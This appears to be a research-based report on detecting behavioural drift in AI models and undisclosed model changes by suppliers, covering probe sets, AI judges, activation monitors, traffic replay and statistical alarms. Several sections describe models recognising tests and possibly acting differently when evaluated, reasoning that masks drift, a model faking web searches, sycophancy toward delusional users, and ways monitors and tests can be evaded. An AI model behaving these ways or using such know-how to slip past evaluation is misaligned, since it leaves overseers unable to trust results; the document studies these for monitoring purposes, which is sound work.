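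The usefulness of an input alarm depends largely on why labels are scarce. The email firm can have staff check a few hundred messages the same day, so it can measure accuracy directly and has little need for an alarm. A hospital predicting 30-day readmissions has to wait a month for any outcome, and until then an input alarm may be the only sign of trouble. The hospital can respond by looking for broken data feeds, reading unusual cases and asking doctors to treat the scores with caution. Retraining immediately would be premature, because the alarm does not show that the model has got worse.

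*TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends monitoring inputs, predictions and confidence while labels are pending, and regularly retesting the model on data from new patients. Retests should happen on a fixed schedule as well as after any alarm, because a hospital that collects labels only when its inputs shift won't check the model when the correct answers change but the inputs don't.

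## How is a change in a model's own behaviour measured?

The most direct way to look for behavioural drift is to ask a system the same questions again and score the answers the same way. Worse results then cannot be due to new kinds of input or a new definition of the right answer.

### Asking the same questions again

The method has five steps:

1. Write a probe set, which is a fixed set of test questions about the behaviour that matters.
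2. Send the questions to the system, several times each if possible, and store the answers with the date and settings.
3. Score each answer with a rule or an AI judge.
4. Later, send the same questions again with the same settings, and score the new answers in the same way.
5. Compare the two sets of scores question by question.

A rule is enough to score answers that have a fixed form. The email firm could send its system 1,000 stored emails and check whether each label matches the one its staff assigned. Writing a rule to determine whether a paragraph of medical advice is harmful is harder, so teams often use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria.

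Comparing results item by item can reveal a change that the totals leave in doubt. Suppose the system gets 900 of 1,000 emails right in March and 880 of the same emails right in June. With two separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Because the emails are the same, the firm can look at just those whose result changed. Say 30 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Forty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about 0.2% of the time, so the system has very probably got worse.

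Many of an AI judge's mistakes matter less when the aim is to detect a change. Kaplan argues that the judge has to treat both versions of the model alike but doesn't have to be more capable than the model it scores. If the model hasn't changed, the judge's biases affect both samples equally and the expected difference in scores is zero.

The biases can still distort the size of a real change. The judge in Kaplan's study labelled 77% of known-harmful medical answers as harmful, and none of the correct ones. With that judge, a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 20% would look like a rise from 7.7% to 15.4%. If all the new harmful answers were of a kind the judge always misses, the rise would not show up.

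The judge also has to stay the same. If its supplier updates it between March and June, the scores can change even though the model hasn't. Teams that store every answer can avoid this by scoring both sets with the same version of the judge.

### Why identical questions get different answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the serving software chooses each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should give identical answers, but in practice they often don't.

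The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total, although repeating the same order gives the same total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a prompt can therefore get slightly different scores for its possible next tokens depending on which other customers' prompts arrive with it. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

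LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch size the largest source of such differences. The fix it describes is to carry out the additions in a way that does not depend on the batch. *The Unseen Variable* reports a test of this fix by Thinking Machines Lab, which sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. Ordinary software produced 80 different answers, while the modified software produced the same answer every time. Customers who use a model over the internet usually cannot choose which software serves it.

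*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* measured how much two small models' answers varied by sending each prompt 20 or 30 times and dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0, this ratio averaged 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, or roughly seven and three distinct answers in 30 runs. At temperature 0.7, almost every answer was different. The study counted any difference in wording as a distinct answer, so many of these answers may have meant the same thing.

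Short answers vary less because fewer tokens can differ, so a probe that asks for a label tends to give steadier results than one that asks for an essay. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities and found less of it in short answers, and in models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The judge's verdicts can vary too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that AI judges, and test suites that check whether an update has broken anything, often rely on the false assumption that temperature 0 makes results repeatable.

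A null test measures how much this noise affects the scores. The team takes two samples from one unchanged model and compares them as if they came from different versions. The true difference is zero, so any difference the team finds is noise.

Two samples taken a minute apart may understate the noise, since they probably come from the same server under a similar load. Kaplan's readings for one unmodified model differed by up to about three percentage points between server instances. Repeating the null test over several days and at different times of day would give a more realistic estimate of the noise.

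### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose a team tests 1,000 answers from each of two versions of a model and finds that the rate of harmful answers has risen from 0.4% to 0.9%. The rate has more than doubled, but the difference between four harmful answers and nine could easily be chance.

To calculate how many answers would be enough, the team has to choose two error rates. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real, called 80% power. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of answers needed from each version is

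n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With rates of 0.004 and 0.009, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.00398 + 0.00892) / 0.005² ≈ 4,050

The team would then expect about 16 harmful answers from the old version and 36 from the new one. By the same formula, detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes only about 680 answers from each version. The rare behaviours that safety teams worry about most therefore need the largest samples to monitor.

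Finding no harmful answers in a sample also doesn't rule out a low rate of them. If the true rate were 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain no harmful ones about 5% of the time.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Answers to reworded versions of one question tend to be alike, so they provide less information than answers to separate questions. In Kaplan's data, this multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the requirement from 4,050 answers to about 12,000. Repeating the same few questions thousands of times doesn't help, because it measures only how the model responds to those questions. Kaplan also found that the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, so a team should usually write more questions before it pays for a better judge.

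### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to behavioural drift in language models. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The first version of the paper asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. It tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. It concluded that the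 model's behaviour had changed, but that the paper gave no evidence of lost ability.

The revised paper added 500 composite numbers and still found a large fall in accuracy. This answers only part of the objection, because the new numbers were easier than the critics'. The critics had left out numbers with prime factors below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four in five of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could therefore have scored well even if it couldn't tell whether a harder number was prime.

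Part of the change was in how GPT-4 followed instructions. The prompt asked it to think step by step. In March it did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters, but in June they averaged four. Similarly, on programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June answers passed the tests, up from 52% in March.

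The critics' distinction between ability and habit is essential to anyone studying what GPT-4 could do. It matters less to a firm whose software feeds the model's code straight into another program, because the software stops working either way. The firm still needs the distinction to choose a remedy, because it can strip out formatting marks in an afternoon but can't restore a lost ability.

As a null test, the study also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. From March to June, 27% of answers changed, so noise cannot explain most of the change. A total score can hide changes in individual answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by about four points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

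### Kaplan's test with known amounts of drift

A report of "no drift" means little unless the reader knows how small a change the test could have detected. Kaplan measured this for two small open models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly, while Qwen3.5-9B has a reasoning phase that users can switch on or off.

The probe set had 30 questions on self-interest, which tested whether the model declined resources, access or independence that its task did not require. Another 30 tested whether it accepted being stopped or modified. Each question had six wordings, giving 180 probes per subject. Kaplan added 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, without paraphrasing them. An AI judge sorted the answers into categories, one of which counted as "aligned", meaning safe and intended.

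Each model version answered every probe twice, as a null test. On self-interest, two samples from the same version typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The smallest change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For self-interest, this was about three points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. Qwen with reasoning on gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers vary less and small changes are easier to detect. For the harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was between 11 and 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

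Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by training copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training data ranged from none to all. Because any extra training can change a model, Kaplan compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice. Even training on correct advice lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

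The table shows how far the share of aligned self-interest answers changed, in percentage points. The last row instead shows how far Qwen's internal state shifted, as a share of the shift in the copy trained only on harmful answers. Kaplan measured this with software from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026).

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
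|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not trained | Not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, answers from the same parameters drifted steadily further as the harmful share grew, and the internal reading also rose steadily. The medical answers followed the same pattern. The copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

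This copy would therefore have passed a safety test run with reasoning on. An operator who later turned reasoning off to save money would have made the system much less safe without changing the model file. Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models with reasoning on and with it off.

It isn't clear why reasoning had this effect. Letting the model reason for just 256 tokens cut the drift at 75% from about 21 points to five. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to remove some of the drift, though the evidence is weaker. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers without it. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Kaplan found little sign that the model reached a harmful position in its reasoning and then hid it. Fewer than 2% of replies combined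 misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

An average over many subjects can also hide drift. In a preliminary run on seven subjects, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan chose self-interest for the main study after seeing this result, and so wrote new questions to test it. On those questions, the score fell by 12 points.

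These results come from two small open models, two training topics and questions in a chat format. Kaplan trained most of the copies only once, and the comparisons with reasoning turned on used different server instances, which can introduce an error of up to three points. Kaplan also caused the drift deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause drift of this kind. It also doesn't show whether reasoning masks drift as thoroughly in large commercial models.

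### Reading a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A trait such as honesty often corresponds roughly to a direction in those numbers. Persona vectors, a technique from 2025, track how far training moves a model along such a direction. Nghiem and colleagues' trait-space monitoring does this for seven traits together: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence. It works as follows:

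1. Give the original model five instructions that express a trait and five that contradict it, each with the same 30 questions.
2. Record the activations at one layer of the model, and average the 150 results of each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction d.
3. Run 115 neutral prompts through the original model and the retrained one, and average the activations of each to get h₀ and h₁.
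4. Calculate the movement along the trait's direction, (h₁ − h₀) · d.
5. Feed the seven movements into a statistical model that predicts the share of misaligned answers, and flag the retrained model if the prediction exceeds 6%.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. If the average activation moves from (2, 1) to (3, 3) and the trait's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the movement along that direction is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2.

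Nghiem and colleagues used a monitor to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They calibrated the monitor on four training datasets and tested it on three others, using 468 snapshots of four open models taken during training. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous snapshots and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. A monitor based on a persona vector missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64.

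The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 training runs in which the model became dangerous, it first flagged a problem before the model's answers crossed the danger threshold in four runs, at the same snapshot in 16 and later in four. Its advantage is that it takes few resources to run, so a team can check every snapshot and run the full set of test questions only on those the monitor flags.

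It also depends heavily on calibration. Without adjustment, the main version missed every dangerous snapshot of a larger Qwen model. Recalibrating on that model's data cut the misses to 16%. A monitor calibrated on a safe starting model failed on models that were already misaligned, and recalibration did not fully solve the problem.

Internal readings can also show a change that does no harm. In Kaplan's study, training on correct medical advice alone shifted Qwen's reading for power-seeking without making its answers less aligned. Harmful advice shifted the reading further, but only by about half as much as the correct advice had. An evaluator therefore needs a copy of the model trained on harmless data for comparison.

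All these methods require access to the model's activations, which developers have, as does anyone running an open model on their own computers. A bank that sends prompts to a supplier's model receives only the answers, so it has to rely on probes or ask the supplier for the readings. Kaplan's results suggest that testing with reasoning off can recover much of the same information, if the supplier allows that setting.

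### Models that recognise tests

A probe set is useful only if the model answers it much as it would answer a real user. Many models can tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each came from. The models' AUROC in telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest commercial model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

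*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that activations differed between test and deployment prompts in all six models it examined. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that recognising tests and behaving differently in them can diverge substantially. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

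Two AI judges rated Kaplan's probes an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, so the probes were easy to recognise. But answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. The condition with the most talk of being tested, in which Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt, produced no drift. These results are somewhat reassuring about accidental drift, but Kaplan did not study models that deliberately conceal drift.

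Test recognition is a particular problem when comparing versions, because a new version may be better at it than the old one. Its probe scores could then improve while its behaviour with real users stays the same or gets worse. A constant bias in the judge, by contrast, cancels out if the model's behaviour has not changed.

### Scoring real traffic

One method is to score answers from real use, most simply by having an AI judge rate a random sample each month. The sample reflects what users actually ask, but a change in the scores could come from either behavioural drift or distribution shift. If more users start asking about medication, the share of harmful answers may rise even though the model responds to each question as it did before.

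Replaying the same old conversations through two models separates a change in the model's behaviour from a change in its inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI replays conversations. The company takes real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. A new model writes the next reply, and AI judges check it for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

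Replayed conversations also look much less like tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, the model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The main clues in the traditional tests were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

That comparison may be too favourable, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the replayed conversations, whereas a new model would have to continue a conversation that a different model began. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues found that the original model's style affected whether a conversation looked like a test, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models.

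OpenAI checked its forecasts against what happened after release. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 types of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so for seven. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with its live answers, much as in a null test. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the live product.

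Misbehaviour rates also often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during those periods, so the variation may not have come from the model's parameters. Even so, a single week of live traffic would be a poor baseline.

Real traffic contains few failures, so this approach needs very large samples. Telling a rate of 10 per 100,000 from a rate of 20 per 100,000 takes about 235,000 replies from each version, by the formula above. OpenAI had about 1.3 million conversations, far more than most firms could collect. Even that may be too few for the most serious failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

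The judges can count only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already defined. OpenAI therefore also searches replayed conversations for new kinds. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another approach, in which a reasoning model checks users' responses to an answer for signs that something went wrong.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether they could instead replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions of OpenAI's real misbehaviour rates based on WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for agentic misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

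## How can a customer tell that a supplier has changed a model?

Suppose the email firm sends each message to a supplier's model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The firm's instructions, settings and code match their approved versions, and its change log has no new entry. Meanwhile, the supplier may retrain the model, move it to different servers or replace it with another model under the same name. It may also quantize the model, storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it costs less to run.

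A customer can't hash a model file stored on the supplier's computers. In principle, the supplier could attach a cryptographic proof to each answer to show which model produced it. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) puts the time for one kind of proof at several minutes, even for a fairly small model. In practice, customers have to rely on what the supplier tells them and on tests of the answers they receive.

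### What a version name fixes

Each API request names a model. Some names always refer to one version, while others move to a newer version when the supplier updates them, and the two kinds can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic explains in its developer documentation that claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the latest dated version of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to a single fixed version. The company says that, from the 4.6 generation on, it does not update the parameters or configuration behind an existing name and releases any update under a new one.

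OpenAI also offers fixed versions, called snapshots. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for that model, snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent, but the page lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra. OpenAI updates another name, chat-latest, to match the model in ChatGPT. Its *Changelog* records updates to chat-latest in June, August and October 2026, and recommends other models for commercial products.

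A model's answers can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in how they processed images, kept the same names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025 also changed answers without a new model version. Suppliers also change the software around a model. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed how its service for agents condenses long conversations by default.

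A customer also cannot keep a fixed version forever. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. It makes an exception where safety or compliance requires faster action. In practice the notice can be shorter than six months, as when OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later. A retirement notice still gives customers time to test the replacement.

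### One name, two months apart

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found this with gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that OpenAI said pointed to the version of GPT-5 then running in ChatGPT. In 14 conversations of 20 turns each, another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who, for example, showed signs of mania or suspected a conspiracy. GPT-5 graded the replies for four harmful behaviours, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help.

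In mid-August 2025, the replies showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In early October, replies from the model under the same name showed clearly more helpful behaviour than harmful. The August results came from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, whose design Kirgis and colleagues reused, so differences in procedure could have contributed to the change. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests that these differences were not the main cause. Kaplan notes that this study and similar ones don't state how small a change they could have detected, though that matters less for a reversal this large.

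Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if a company can deploy something different the next day. That is too strong for models whose names always refer to the same version, and OpenAI had said that the model behind this name would change along with ChatGPT. But researchers who want to study ChatGPT itself need to use this name. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, researchers ask for a dated version so that their published results stay valid.

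Tests through the API may also misrepresent how the ChatGPT app behaves. In the October tests, human graders found about 70% more harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API than in the app, even though OpenAI offered the API model name used in those tests for evaluating the app's model.

### Comparing two samples of answers

A customer who sees only a model's answers can still test whether the model has changed by collecting one sample of answers now and another later, then checking whether both could have come from the same model. For an open model, the first sample can come from a copy the customer runs itself.

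In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this idea into a general test using maximum mean discrepancy, which can also detect shifts in inputs. They scored two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token. If each word is one token, "Paris is lovely" and "Paris is crowded" match at two positions out of three. If the model hasn't changed, answers should match about as often across the two samples as within each one.

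With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting quantization or a hidden watermark in the text. It could also detect fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Fine-tuning a model on computer code detectably changed even how it continued Wikipedia articles.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. They compared each service with Meta's published parameters at two levels of precision, and failed the 11 that differed from both. Each test cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed, but the paper discloses this and none of the companies knew the results before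 publication.

A model's answers can change without getting worse. On programming problems, the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy. Some pairs had a large measured distance because both services were usually wrong, but in different ways.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three resellers of access to well-known models. The models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave answers distinguishable from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller supplies the models it advertises, because the test covers only the prompts it uses.

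### Log probabilities of a single token

Checking a service every hour with hundreds of long answers soon becomes expensive. DailyBench, a project that ran standard test questions on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal in log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to its possible next tokens. Their method works as follows:

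1. Send the letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Services that offer this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request to build up an earlier and a later sample of equal size.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log probability in that response.
4. Average each token's log probability within each sample.
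5. Calculate the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

   S = (1/n) × Σ |earlier average for token i − later average for token i|

   where n is the number of different tokens.
6. Get a p-value for S by shuffling the responses between the samples, as with maximum mean discrepancy.

Suppose the model's two most likely tokens have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and after a change these become 56% and 33%. The log probabilities move from −0.51 to −0.58 and from −1.20 to −1.11, so S, the average size of the two moves, is (0.07 + 0.09)/2 = 0.08. A customer would need about 2,400 answers from each version to detect the fall from 60% to 56% by counting how often the model chose each token. Log probabilities show the fall directly, apart from small fluctuations caused by rounding and other customers' traffic.

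The prompt doesn't have to relate to what the supplier changed. Fine-tuning and quantization usually alter most of a model's parameters, so they slightly shift its response even to the meaningless prompt "x". Longer prompts performed only about 1% better.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of small, known changes. It makes 58 altered versions of a model in four main ways:

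- ordinary fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 conversations, one per training step
- a cheaper kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters
- deleting parameters, from about one in a thousand up to all of them
- adding random noise to the parameters

The team applied it to five open models, producing 290 altered versions. AUROC here measures how well each method distinguished altered models from the originals. The costs are for one round of questions every hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

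| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Log probabilities worked best and cost about a thousandth as much as the next cheapest method. They could reveal a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was much harder for every method to detect, probably because it changes the model so little. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the parameters about 1/3,000 as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

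### What log probabilities revealed on live services

Chauvin and colleagues also sent "x" every hour to 189 live services from ten companies for more than four months in 2025. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next 24. Because they didn't know when real changes occurred, they used a strict rule that S had to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

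An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The live monitor would not have reported the change in the example above, which had an S of 0.08. It was therefore far less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest, and it probably missed many small changes.

It still found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or nearly one per service per year. Of these, 34 involved open models, though companies that host open models also ran most of the services in the study. It found none on the 19 services from OpenAI. The team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, which fits the findings but doesn't confirm any particular change.

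### Prompts with two tied answers

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore developed a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the answer.

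A model gives each token a score, and the temperature T controls how much a difference in scores matters. For tokens A and B with scores z_A and z_B,

probability of A / probability of B = exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

Suppose tokens A and B have tied scores, and a small change to the model raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's share of the answers rises from 50% to only 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, the model goes from an even split to picking A about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as often as B. If one token already had a clear lead, the model would give that token before and after the change, so the customer wouldn't detect the change.

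Exact ties should be very rare, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations between requests can decide which of two close tokens comes first. The method has four steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to measure how often each answer occurs.
3. Later, send each of the five prompts three more times.
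4. For each prompt, add up the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer and halve the total. Average the results over the five prompts.

If a prompt used to produce A and B equally often and now produces only A, its distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. An unchanged model would give three matching answers to one such prompt a quarter of the time, so the method uses several prompts. The chance of an unchanged model giving three matching answers on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

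On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to temperature 0, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial services for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them.

They then checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public change log confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter model. A customer's program could keep requesting the old model by name and get answers from the new one. Two other changes, to a DeepSeek model at other companies, may reflect a similar replacement. The remaining five have no known explanation.

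### Harmless alarms and missed changes

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change or measures its effect on the customer's work. A supplier that moves a model to different chips may alter its log probabilities without making its answers worse. One of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 study was probably a superficial difference in how a service converted tokens to text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues still want suppliers to disclose any systematic change, because even a harmless one can prevent researchers from reproducing a result.

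For a business, an alarm is mainly a reason to run a slower test. The email firm could rerun its probe set of 1,000 stored emails and ask the supplier what happened on the date of the alarm. If accuracy hasn't changed, the firm can carry on and start a new reference sample.

A test with one short prompt can also miss changes that matter. A text prompt, for example, would not have used the faulty code behind the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A supplier could shorten answers at busy times without affecting the first token. Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to catch. If 1% of requests go to a faulty server, ten test requests have about a 10% chance of reaching it. If the supplier altered a closed model before the customer took its first sample, later comparisons won't reveal that change.

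A supplier could evade the tests by recognising the test requests and sending them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, since customers might notice inconsistencies elsewhere, and that would damage the supplier's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Ordinary product decisions are a more immediate obstacle. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output, which makes single-token checks there more expensive.

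GPT-6 Astra, released a year later, provides no log probabilities, doesn't let customers set the temperature and can't run with reasoning turned off, so neither of the cheap methods would work on it as designed. Customers can still compare whole answers, as Gao and colleagues did, or repeat a fixed set of test questions, but both cost much more per check.

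## When should a monitor raise an alarm?

Most statistical tests compare two samples once. A monitor repeats the comparison every day, or after every request, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm.

### Why repeated tests mislead

If a firm runs an independent test at the 5% level each day and nothing changes, its chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If it tests 50 measures daily, it should expect 2.5 false alarms a day (50 × 0.05). Testing each of the 189 services that Chauvin and colleagues watched daily would give about nine a day.

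Adding each day's results to one growing sample doesn't solve the problem, because every new check is another chance for a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard lower bound on an average, which should exceed the true average 10% of the time. It did so about 10% of the time when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. When they checked it repeatedly as the data came in, the share of runs in which it had been too high at least once soon passed 10%.

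With the Bonferroni correction, a monitor that tests 50 measures daily for 30 days would raise an alarm only when one of the 1,500 tests gives a p-value below about 0.003%. A monitor with no end date needs a stricter limit for each later test, which makes small changes harder to detect.

### False alarms and detection delay

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The average run length is the average number of cases before a false alarm if nothing changes. The detection delay is the number of cases between a real change and the alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

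*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a stream of random numbers whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th number. The numbers vary so much (standard deviation 1) that nobody could see the rise on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the monitor raised the alarm 60 numbers after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted sooner but also raised a false alarm at the 112th number.

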